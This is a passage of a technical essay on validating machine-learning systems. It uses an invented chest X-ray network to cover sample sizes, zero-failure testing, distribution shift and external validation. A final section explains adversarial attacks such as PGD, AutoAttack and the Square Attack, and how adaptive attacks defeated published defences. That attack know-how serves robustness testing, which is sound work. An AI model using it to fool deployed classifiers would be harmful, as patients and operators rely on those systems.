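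A one-sided bound is legitimate because the maker only needs to rule out low sensitivity, but it requires less evidence than a two-sided interval. A network with a true sensitivity of exactly 95 per cent has a 3.6 per cent chance of missing 12 or fewer. That is below the 5 per cent risk that a one-sided test allows but above the 2.5 per cent that a two-sided interval allows at each end. If the maker had promised the two-sided interval, switching to the one-sided bound after seeing the 12 misses would lower the standard for passing.

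A larger test set would help more than a change of method. With 400 collapses, a network can miss at most 11 and still pass under the two-sided Wilson interval, but a network whose true sensitivity is 97 per cent will miss more than 11 over half the time. The maker needs about 800 collapses to give such a network an 80 per cent chance of passing.

### Reporting subgroups

An overall figure can hide a group of patients for whom the network works badly, so the maker should report results separately by age, sex and scanner. But each group contains fewer cases, which makes its results less certain. If 50 of the 400 collapses come from patients over 80 and the network flags all 50, its measured sensitivity for that group is 100 per cent. The one-sided lower bound is only about 94.2 per cent, however, so the test cannot establish a sensitivity of 95 per cent for that group.

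The requirement from the previous section is 95 per cent on each of four scanners. With 100 collapses per scanner and 3 misses on one of them, the interval for that scanner runs from 91.5 to 99.0 per cent. At about 800 collapses per scanner, the maker would need more than 3,000 in total, which means searching more than 300,000 X-rays.

Testing many groups also makes a false alarm more likely. With ten separate groups tested at 95 per cent confidence, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one interval misses the true value. A single bad result among ten may be due to chance, so the maker should collect more cases from that group before dismissing the result or rebuilding the network.

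### Using the same test set again

A test set loses value when the maker uses its results to improve the network. Suppose a maker trains 20 networks that all have a true sensitivity of 95 per cent, tests them on the same 400 collapses and keeps the best. If their errors are independent, the best one has a slightly better than even chance of missing 12 or fewer. The maker would then report a sensitivity of at least 97 per cent for a network that is no better than the other 19. In practice, networks tend to fail on the same images, which makes the effect smaller.

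*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) examined the effect of years of reuse on two famous test sets of photographs. The researchers collected new photographs by the original procedures and ran existing networks on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on the smaller CIFAR-10. Reuse does not seem to be the main cause, because the networks that did better on the old photographs also did better on the new ones. The researchers concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. This is reassuring about reuse, but luck plays a much larger part in a test set of 400 collapses than in these sets of thousands of images. The result also shows that small differences in how people collect a test set can change measured accuracy by more than the full width of the confidence interval.

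The safest practice is to tune the network on other data and use the test set only once. If the maker retrains the network on the 12 images it missed, a perfect score on the same 400 proves very little, so the new version needs to be tested on new X-rays.

### What a test without failures proves

The strongest result any test can give is no failures at all. The earlier example, in which 300 correct X-rays limited the error rate to 1 per cent, is one case of a general rule. If a system fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that n independently drawn inputs all succeed is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, and the tester needs an n that brings this chance down to 5 per cent:

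(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. The tester therefore needs about 3/p successes. Equivalently, n successes bound the failure rate at about 3/n.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| One in a billion | about 3 billion |

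To allow one failure and still show a failure rate below 5 per cent, the maker must plan for 93 trials from the start. Running 59 trials, seeing one failure and then adding more until the figures look right would invalidate the calculation.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this formula to automated cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. An automated car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it is no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

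That is the most favourable case. If the cars are 20 per cent safer than human drivers, a test needs about 5 billion miles to have a 50 per cent chance of showing it, and 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet, to have an 80 per cent chance. Crashes are much more frequent than deaths, so 1.6 million miles without a crash, about a month's driving for the fleet, would show that the cars crash no more often than people do. A fleet of 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in under seven weeks, but that would mean putting all those cars on public roads before anyone had shown they were safe.

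### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Some systems have to be far more reliable than a car. The usual example is aviation, which has a target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated the test time for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single failure would take on average more than 1.1 million years to appear with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

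They also examined two ways of shortening the test, one of which is to correct each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In the data they used, the most frequent faults appeared early and the remaining ones became harder and harder to find. Under their model, testers of one program would have had to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one alone would have taken 340,000 years.

The other is to have several teams write the same program and let the versions vote. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs and they fail independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, with 27 versions and a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than independent versions would. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explain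 that some inputs are difficult, so a failure of one version makes a failure of another more likely. Two X-ray networks could therefore overlook the same faint collapse. The tester would have to measure how often versions fail together, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, a system that receives only one input a month, which can be tested in 16 days if each test takes a tenth of a second. At that speed, a hundred computers could run the X-ray network on 3 billion images in about five weeks, but labeling the images would take about 50,000 working years of radiologists' time if two radiologists each spent a minute on every image.

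Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by a different route. In the Bayesian approach, an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. If the observer starts with no particular belief, and the system runs for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, a system thus has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. For an observer to conclude from this test that the system has an even chance of lasting a million hours, they must have thought the chance was almost that high before the test began. In one example, the observer's initial estimate is 45.8 per cent, and the test raises it to 50 per cent.

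*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that even IEC 61508, a standard for safety-related electronics, recognises how hard it is to show such reliability by statistical testing. Littlewood and Strigini's most practical suggestion is to design the system around the software so that the software need not be so reliable. British guidelines for nuclear plants, for example, told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. In the X-ray example, the network need not be so reliable because a radiologist reads every image.

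### How prior evidence and simulation reduce the number

Besides road tests, a car's maker may have other evidence of safety, such as a proof that a simple emergency-stop system works or billions of simulated miles. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) propose a cautious way to count such evidence. Before the road test, the assessor states only how confident they are that the car meets an ambitious target. They then assume the least favourable distribution of beliefs consistent with that confidence.

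For a test without deaths, the least favourable case is simple. With probability θ the car only just meets the target rate ε, and otherwise its rate is just above p, the highest acceptable rate. The number of miles needed for 95 per cent confidence is then approximately

n ≈ ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

Let p be the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and let the target be a hundred times safer.

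| Confidence in the target before the road test | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), an earlier version of the study, also compares 69 million miles with 275 million. The smaller figure is enough if the prior confidence is justified, but at 95 per cent prior confidence the method requires no road testing at all. It can also require more driving than other methods, and in an example with 43 deaths it required 10 to 20 times as many miles.

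Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the 90 per cent figure on how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, later proved safe. Littlewood and Strigini use a formula in which an observer who starts without a view and sees n successes in n attempts should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90 per cent takes eight successes. For whole cars, that would mean eight earlier models, each known to be a hundred times safer than human drivers. Showing this for one model would take about 27.5 billion miles without a death. The argument is more plausible for a simple emergency-stop system, which engineers can check by conventional methods.

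The calculation also assumes a constant failure rate. Makers update their software and send cars to new cities, and Zhao and colleagues use a new failure rate after a major change of either kind, with separate assumptions about how it relates to the old one.

Simulated miles help only to the extent that the simulator produces failures as the road does. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) compares tests that concentrate on dangerous situations with ordinary test miles and finds that neither is always better. It also gives an example of formal reasoning about the agreement between simulated and real results. The maker of the X-ray network could likewise draw artificial collapses into healthy X-rays to produce thousands of test images. The maker would still have to compare the network's sensitivity on these images with its sensitivity on real collapses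 to know whether the simulated result is any guide to its sensitivity in patients.

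## Checking whether the measured accuracy holds in use

The interval for the invented X-ray network's sensitivity, 94.8 to 98.3 per cent, holds only for patients from the same source as the 400 collapses in its test set.

Suppose 320 of the collapses were large and 80 were small, and the network flagged 317 large ones and 71 small ones. At a hospital where half of all collapses are small, the same network would flag about 94 per cent, which is below the lower end of the interval. The interval was calculated correctly, and a larger test set would only have narrowed it around 97 per cent. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, describes statistical guarantees in general as brittle under distribution shift.

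### What can change

The extra small collapses are an example of covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the correct answer for each image does not. A new scanner that records softer images can also cause covariate shift.

In label shift, the classes become more or less common, but the images within each class look the same. With one collapse per 100 X-rays, 11 per cent of the network's flags were right. In an emergency department with ten collapses per 100 X-rays, 57 per cent would be right, and in a screening programme with one per 1,000, about 1 per cent would be. Sensitivity and specificity would be the same in all three cases.

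*Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* reports figures from four centres in two countries. Fluid around the lung was present in 4.3 per cent of patients at one centre and 32.9 per cent at another, and the share of flags that were correct ranged from 14 to 89 per cent. If a program had a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent at every centre, that share would still range from 26 to 80 per cent, so prevalence alone could explain most of the spread. Sensitivity also varied, from 69 to 91 per cent, but one centre had only 13 patients with the condition, and the researchers treat the differences between centres as exploratory.

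In concept shift, the right answer for the same image changes. Suppose the radiologists who labelled the test set ignored gaps narrower than 5 mm between the lung and chest wall, but under a new guideline, they must count every visible gap. The same X-rays with narrow gaps now count as showing collapsed lungs.

### A bound on the error after a shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how much worse a classifier can do on new data:

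new error of h ≤ old error of h + ½d + λ

Here h is any classifier from a set H, such as all networks with a given layout. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some fraction of the old inputs and some fraction of the new ones. The distance d is twice the largest difference between these two fractions over all pairs. λ is the sum of old and new error for h*, the classifier in H for which that sum is smallest.

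The proof starts with the new error of h, which is at most the new error of h* plus the share of new inputs on which h and h* disagree. By the definition of d, this share exceeds the corresponding share of old inputs by at most ½d. On old inputs, h and h* can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so the share on which they disagree is at most the sum of their old errors. The new error of h is therefore at most its old error plus ½d plus λ, where λ is the sum of the old and new errors of h*.

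If the X-ray network is wrong on 8 per cent of old X-rays, ½d is 3 percentage points and λ is 2, the network's error at the new hospital is at most 13 per cent. The maker can measure the error on old X-rays with the test set and estimate d from unlabelled X-rays. The estimate of d needs a correction for sample size. This correction grows with the VC dimension of H, which measures how many different ways the classifiers in H can sort inputs. With a VC dimension of a million, the maker would need hundreds of billions of X-rays to bring the correction down to 5 percentage points.

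The third term, λ, is a more basic obstacle because it includes the error of h* on the new X-rays, which nobody can calculate without the right answers. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, repeats that λ cannot generally be estimated without new labels. No amount of unlabelled data can complete the check. Any conclusion from such data depends on the assumption that some classifier in H would do well on both the old and the new X-rays.

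A network's sensitivity can fall sharply even when λ is small, because the bound concerns the share of all answers that are wrong. Suppose 50 of 10,000 X-rays show a narrow gap that counts as a collapse only under the new guideline. Any answer a network gives for these images is wrong under one of the two definitions, which adds only half a percentage point to λ. But the number of collapses rises from 100 to 150. If the network flags the narrow gaps as rarely as it flags healthy lungs, its sensitivity falls from 97 to about 67 per cent.

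*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that accuracy on old inputs may not carry over to new ones even if every input keeps its correct label. Its example uses evenly spaced points on a line. The old inputs are every other point and all belong to class 0, while the new inputs are the points in between and all belong to class 1. The available classifiers can only cut the line in two. If the points are close together, these classifiers can barely distinguish the old inputs from the new, and no point changes its class. Yet a classifier that is right on all the old inputs is wrong on nearly all the new ones. Giving more weight to old examples that resemble the new data is not a reliable remedy, because it can help in one task and do harm in another, and the two tasks can't be told apart without labels for the new data.

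### Testing at other hospitals

The most direct check before release is external validation, testing the finished network on labelled data from places that supplied none of its training data. Even modest differences between datasets can lower accuracy, as Recht and colleagues found with their new ImageNet photographs, and data from two hospitals usually differ in more ways than two collections made by the same procedure.

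Recent medical results vary widely. *NeuroPlast* reports outside tests of one network that finds pneumonia on chest X-rays and another that classifies skin lesions. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* tests five versions of a chest X-ray network on two outside collections. *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers* reviews studies by many groups.

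| System | Measure | Original source | Outside data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia on X-rays, *NeuroPlast* | Accuracy | 97.9% | 79.5% |
| Melanoma on skin images, *NeuroPlast* | Sensitivity | 45.2% | 18.6% |
| Findings on chest X-rays, one version in *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer* | AUROC | 0.793 | 0.783 |
| Parkinson's disease from speech, one study in *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers* | AUROC | 0.98 | 0.78 |
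| Parkinson's disease from brain scans, another study in the same review | Accuracy | 96.4% | 98.2% |

AUROC is the chance that a network gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. It measures how well the network ranks patients, regardless of where the maker sets the cut-off. The pneumonia network still had an AUROC of 0.949 on outside data, but it flagged about 41 per cent of the healthy patients. To choose a new cut-off, the maker would need labelled X-rays from the new hospital. The five chest X-ray networks lost only 0.9 to 2.7 points of AUROC, but this doesn't show that their false alarms would stay within a fixed limit. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, a meta-analysis of intensive-care models, found milder losses of AUROC than its authors expected. It also cites a sepsis-prediction competition in which AUROC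 fell only mildly at a new hospital, but the predictions scored worse than making no predictions on a measure of timely warnings.

Large losses of accuracy are common enough that a maker should expect them. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* reports that an earlier review found a loss of more than 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1, in almost a quarter of the studies with outside data. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, the average loss was 0.12. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* found some decline in all six models it examined, and the decline was often mainly in specificity. One of the six, a fracture detection model, produced many more false alarms in older patients than in younger ones.

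Many researchers never test their models on outside data. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* reviewed 169 studies of AI for chronic kidney disease. Only 21 used outside data, and 136 had no clearly identifiable independent test set. Published drops in accuracy therefore come from a minority of models, which may not be typical.

Even a good result at several hospitals is weak evidence of how a network will perform at the next one. Thousands of X-rays from one hospital give a precise figure for that hospital, but an estimate of how often the network fails at new hospitals must count each hospital as one trial. By the rule for tests without failures, a maker would need satisfactory results at 59 out of 59 randomly chosen hospitals to show with 95 per cent confidence that the network falls short at fewer than one hospital in 20. In practice, makers test wherever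 they can get data. *TRIAGE* asks them to report results for each site as well as any pooled average. Performance may also change over time. *From bedside to bench* argues that no tool is ever fully validated, because populations and medical care keep changing.

### Corruption tests and underspecification

A cheaper check is to damage the existing test images. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, noise and fog, to ImageNet photographs at five strengths each. The maker of the X-ray network could add scanner noise to the 400 images of collapses and measure sensitivity again without paying for new labels, as long as each collapse stays visible. However, this check covers only the chosen kinds of damage, usually one at a time. It cannot test the network on diseases missing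 from the original images, and artificial blur may differ from the blur of a real scanner.

Corruption tests also reveal differences between networks that seem equally good. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained a photo classifier 50 times, changing only the random start. The resulting networks were almost equally accurate on ordinary test images, but their accuracy on corrupted images varied much more. Networks that grade eye disease showed the same pattern on pictures from a camera type missing from the training data. The researchers call this underspecification, meaning that the training data and the accuracy test don't determine which of many different networks the maker gets. An external validation therefore applies only to the exact weights the maker tested. If the maker retrains the X-ray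 network, the new version could match the old one on the test set and still do worse on one of the four scanners.

### Detecting a shift without labels

Once a hospital uses the network, software can compare incoming X-rays with the old ones. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues describe a method that labels every old image 0 and every new image 1, then trains a second classifier, the detector, to tell them apart. If the detector mistakes a share a of the old images for new and a share b of the new images for old, the estimated distance between the two sets of images is 2(1 − a − b). This is 0 if the detector is only guessing and 2 if it separates the sets perfectly.

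A detector can raise an alarm when accuracy has not fallen. If the new hospital prints the letter L in a different corner of the image, a detector can separate the two collections perfectly, even if the network ignores the letter. A detector can also miss a fall in accuracy. It cannot detect the new guideline, which changes no images, and it will hardly react if a faulty scanner plate spoils one X-ray in 500. Even if a detector fails to separate the two collections, they may still differ. Finding the best possible detector is computationally intractable for most sets of classifiers, so the maker may have trained a poor one.

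### Labelling X-rays after release

To measure accuracy in use directly, the maker has to draw a random sample of X-rays from the hospital and have radiologists label them. This check covers every kind of shift, including changes in the definition of a collapse, but it is slow. A hospital that takes 3,300 chest X-rays a month can expect about 33 collapses, and finding them all takes 110 hours of work if two radiologists each spend a minute on every image.

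With so few collapses, the number of misses varies a lot by chance. A network with a sensitivity of 97 per cent misses about one of the 33. If the maker investigates whenever there are three or more misses in a month, it will investigate in about 8 per cent of months, or roughly once a year, even though nothing is wrong. If sensitivity drops to 90 per cent, the maker will still see fewer than three misses in about 35 per cent of months. Combining several months of data gives a more certain answer, but if the network has become worse, patients are exposed to it in the meantime.

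Labelling only the flagged X-rays would save most of the work, but it would reveal only false alarms, not missed cases. Using the radiologists' routine reports would take even less work, but doctors who have seen the network's flag may be more inclined to agree with it. Device regulators often require monitoring after release, but this requirement does not provide the correct labels needed to measure accuracy.

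### Algorithms that certify their accuracy or decline

Some researchers have asked whether an algorithm could recognise when unlabelled data is good enough. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, give an algorithm labelled old inputs and unlabelled new ones. The algorithm either accepts the new data and outputs a classifier, or rejects the data. It must meet two conditions with high probability:

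- Soundness: if it accepts, the classifier's error on the new data is at most a limit ε chosen in advance.
- Completeness: if the new inputs come from the same distribution as the old ones, it accepts.

"Completeness" here only prevents the algorithm from rejecting everything. In this basic form, the algorithm may still reject a harmless shift.

One of their methods calculates the average of each input number and of each product of up to k input numbers in the new data, and rejects the data if any average differs too much from its expected value. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the old data and uses the polynomial's sign as the classifier. This works if every classifier in the chosen set lies between two polynomials that are close together on the old data. The averages determine the average gap between these two polynomials, so if the averages match, the gap stays small on the new data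 too.

The method makes strong assumptions about the old inputs, though none about the new ones. Most of the results assume that the old inputs follow a bell curve in every direction or consist of independent coin flips, and neither is true of the pixels of an X-ray. The method also requires too much computation for images. An image with 1,048,576 pixels has about 550 billion products of two pixels, before counting products of three. For some kinds of classifier, Klivans and colleagues prove that the running time of any such algorithm grows exponentially with the number of values in each input.

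The basic guarantee also assumes that one classifier in the set is right on all the old and new data. Without this assumption, the error limit includes a multiple of λ, the lowest sum of errors on the old and new data that any one classifier in the set can achieve. Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid a term of that order. An algorithm could therefore accept the X-rays labelled under the new guideline, because it cannot detect that λ has grown. Later versions of the guarantee limit the error to λ plus the smallest possible error on the old data plus ε. With no shift, this limit is three times the best classifier's error plus ε, because λ counts that error twice. Stavropoulos found a stricter condition that removes the separate term for error on the old data but keeps λ.

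*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to networks that predict a number. For networks with one hidden layer of smooth units, the running time grows only polynomially if the old inputs are bounded and extreme values are rare enough. For more general networks, it rises steeply with the number of layers. The algorithm fits its own function, so it does not certify a network that the maker has already trained. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) quotes an earlier result that does apply to any given classifier. That result also requires comparing averages weighted by the classifier's answers, and X-rays would again need far too many of them.

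Their own algorithm rejects single inputs instead of a whole data set, which would suit a hospital better because a radiologist could read the rejected X-rays first. It repeatedly looks for a polynomial that takes large values much more often on the new inputs than on the old, and rejects the inputs on which the polynomial is large. The maker chooses η, the largest share of old inputs that the algorithm may reject. A smaller η weakens the guarantee, because the limit on the error includes the sum of two error rates on the old data, divided by η. One is the error rate of the best classifier for the old data, and the other is that of the best classifier for the old and new data together. If the two rates sum to 1 per cent, they add 10 percentage points to the limit when η is 10 per cent, and 20 when η is 5 per cent.

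A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the need for assumptions about the old inputs, even for classifiers that compare a single weighted sum with a threshold. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) show in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that an efficient algorithm that worked without them would also solve a problem that computer scientists have long believed to be intractable. For these simple classifiers, the difficulty disappears if the algorithm can obtain correct labels for inputs of its choice before it receives the new data. For X-rays, radiologists would have to label images that the algorithm generated, some of which might not resemble any patient's chest.

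## Searching for failures and deciding when to stop

Under the invented maker's noise clause, the flag must never change when the pixels of any of 200 named X-rays are changed by up to 2 grey levels. Each X-ray has far too many such variants to test them all, so it matters a great deal which ones the tester chooses. Researchers call a program that searches for harmful changes an attack, even when no one intends harm. A slightly changed image that the network gets wrong is called an adversarial example.

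### Random changes and gradients

The simplest attack adds random noise, and it is usually weak. Suppose that brightening any one pixel by one grey level moves the X-ray network's score by a ten-millionth, up for some pixels and down for others. If the tester changes every pixel by 2 levels in a random direction, most of the effects cancel out and the score typically moves by about 0.0002. If the tester instead changes every pixel by 2 levels in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 0.21. With a threshold of 0.5, an X-ray that scored 0.6 would then no longer be flagged. Random noise would practically never produce this change.

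Testers can still use random noise to estimate how often such changes remove the flag. If 299 random changes all leave the flag in place, the tester can state with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of such changes would remove it. That may be enough for a hospital concerned only about scanner noise, provided the random changes resemble that noise. It does not establish the "never" in the clause, because some changes could still remove the flag.

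A gradient search works out the useful direction for each pixel. It uses the calculation by which training adjusts the weights, but applies it to the pixels of the image and leaves the weights fixed. The most common method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) write out in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. It starts from a random image within the limit and repeats one step. When the limit applies to each pixel separately, the step is

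xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · sign(∇L(xᵢ, y)))

Here xᵢ is the image after i steps, y is the right answer, and α is the step size. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from y. The gradient ∇L lists, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. "Sign" keeps only the direction, +1 or −1. Proj moves any pixel that has passed the limit back to it.

For a pixel with an original brightness of 100 and a limit of 2, the permitted range is 98 to 102. If the search starts at 101 with a step size of 1 and the gradient is positive, the first step takes the pixel to 102. The next step would take it to 103, and Proj returns it to 102. Its brightness may decrease later, because the gradient at one pixel depends on all the others.

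The tester chooses the loss, the step size, the number of steps and the number of random starts. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used between 100 and 10,000 steps, depending on how quickly the search converged. A related method searches for the smallest change that alters the answer. If it removed an X-ray's flag with a change of 3 grey levels, the maker would know that the X-ray passes the noise clause narrowly at best.

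### Black-box searches and standard suites

A hospital that buys the network may see only its scores, not the weights needed to calculate a gradient. The hospital can still use a black-box search, which runs the network and needs only its outputs. One such search, the Square Attack, changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that bring the network closer to an error. These searches also help a maker who has the weights, because they still work when the gradient is misleading.

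In 2020, Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a suite called AutoAttack, which needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one looks for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify an image, and one is the Square Attack. A network's robust accuracy is the share of images that it classifies correctly both before and after each of the four attacks. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), many networks that had seemed reliable did significantly worse under AutoAttack.

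Small differences in the test procedure affect the result. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) notes that PGD with 40 steps tends to give a robust accuracy about 1 per cent higher than AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out one of AutoAttack's four attacks and used a quarter of the test images, and its figures were about 0.5 per cent above the official ones. Differences of this size can separate neighbouring places in a ranking.

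### What a search can prove

One image that stays within the limit and changes the flag disproves the noise clause for that X-ray. Anyone who has the network can check the image in seconds, and someone should, because attack programs can contain mistakes. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues reported reducing a defended network's accuracy almost to zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found that their program measured the limit of 8/255 from the previous round's image instead of the original, so the changes reached about 30/255 after four rounds and could reach 160/255 after 20. Zhang confirmed the mistake. With the limit enforced, Fort measured an accuracy of more than 20 per cent. But he had helped to invent the defence, he calls the figure preliminary, and he tested a stronger version of the network than Zhang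 and colleagues had attacked.

An image altered within the limit may also no longer fit its label, as with the handwritten digits. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people images that AutoAttack had used to fool their best network, and estimated that about 10 per cent of attacked images no longer fit their original label. The maker of the X-ray network should therefore have radiologists check every supposed counterexample.

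Even a genuine counterexample doesn't show how often the network will fail in a hospital. The failure may require a million pixels to change in exactly the right directions, and scanner noise will almost never change them that way.

When a search finds no adversarial example, the tester cannot tell whether none exists among the images it did not try or whether the search was too weak to find one. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one way past a defence, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on true robust accuracy, and a better search can only lower the measured figure.

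### Defences that passed their inventors' tests

A defence is a change to a network, its training or its inputs meant to make adversarial examples ineffective. Many defences have looked strong only because the tests were weak. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) cites ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, all of which Carlini and Wagner evaded.

Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences from papers accepted in 2018 by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were meant to withstand an attacker who knows the network's weights, and none had a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on what the researchers call obfuscated gradients. These seven made the gradient useless to an attacker but left the adversarial examples in place. New attacks defeated six of them completely and one partly. When each defence was tested on its own against these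 attacks, four had an accuracy of 0 per cent, two had 5 and 9 per cent, and the partly defeated one had 55 per cent.

Suppose, for example, that a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 8 to remove noise before the image reaches the network. A tiny change in brightness then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But a pixel at 99 becomes 96 and a pixel at 101 becomes 104, so a change of 2 grey levels can turn into one of 8. The rounding may therefore make the network easier to fool, even though it stops PGD from working. The remedy of Athalye and colleagues is to run the image through the real rounding but calculate the gradient as if the rounding had left the image unchanged. For defences that add randomness, they average the gradient over many random draws.

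Testing practice then improved. In 2017, hardly any researchers tested their defence against an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for that defence. By 2018 a third did, and by 2020 nearly all did. Tramèr and colleagues picked 13 defences from three leading conferences, almost all of which had been through such tests, and circumvented every one. Most added no robustness. The inventors' tests were often weak because they reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 to illustrate different ideas, not at random, so we can't infer what share of all defences would fail. Even so, an assessor should give little weight to a defence's survival of its inventors' attacks.

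The same mistake has since reappeared in privacy research. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) examines defences meant to stop outsiders from reconstructing a network's training images. Researchers had tested these defences with fixed attacks, and simple adaptations of those attacks recovered substantially more.

### Fitting the search to the system

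No single attack would have defeated all 13 defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that testers must fit the search to the system under test. They advise starting with a simple attack on the whole system, including any input processing, and finding the component on which the defence depends. A higher loss must also reliably indicate that the network is closer to an error.

The tester has to attack the X-ray network and the hospital's image-processing software together. If the software standardises the brightness of each image, an attack on the network alone may produce changes that the software removes, and the tester will wrongly conclude that the network withstands them. The changed image must also use whole grey levels, because the image file can't store fractions.

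A fitted attack still needs tuning. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) describes a defence that includes a detector for suspicious images. The fitted attack is designed to cause a wrong answer and avoid the detector, and a number β sets the weight given to avoiding the detector. The defended network's robust accuracy was 39.6 per cent with β at 0 and 27.2 per cent at 0.1. It rose to 34.7 per cent at 1 because the weight on avoiding the detector was then too high. A tester who had tried only 0 and 1 would have overstated the robust accuracy by 7.5 percentage points, and some other value might lower it further.

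Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a gradient search is not working properly:

- An attack with one step succeeds more often than one with many steps.
- A black-box search succeeds more often than a search that uses the gradient.
- The search sometimes fails even with no limit on the changes. (Without a limit, it could turn any X-ray into any other.)
- Random changes find adversarial examples where the gradient search finds none.
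- Raising the limit does not raise the success rate.

These five signs are useful warnings, but some defences with obfuscated gradients show none of them. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point this out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, and object that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test.

All this takes skilled people a lot of time. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can do the work, and describes the task as hard but not intractable for the models of the time. If such models succeed, makers will have less excuse for leaving out adaptive attacks, but a search that finds no failures still won't prove that none exist.

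### The best results so far

Adversarial training has held up best among the defences. The training program attacks the network as it learns and trains it on the resulting images. Athalye and colleagues measured 47 per cent robust accuracy for such a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports the highest figures from RobustBench, a public ranking of defended networks that uses AutoAttack.

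| Test images | Largest change per pixel | Accuracy on unchanged images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The newest network in this ranking dates from 2024, so better ones may be missing. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper by Wu, Song and colleagues, reports results close to the best in the ranking, with 74.97 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 44.07 per cent on CIFAR-100.

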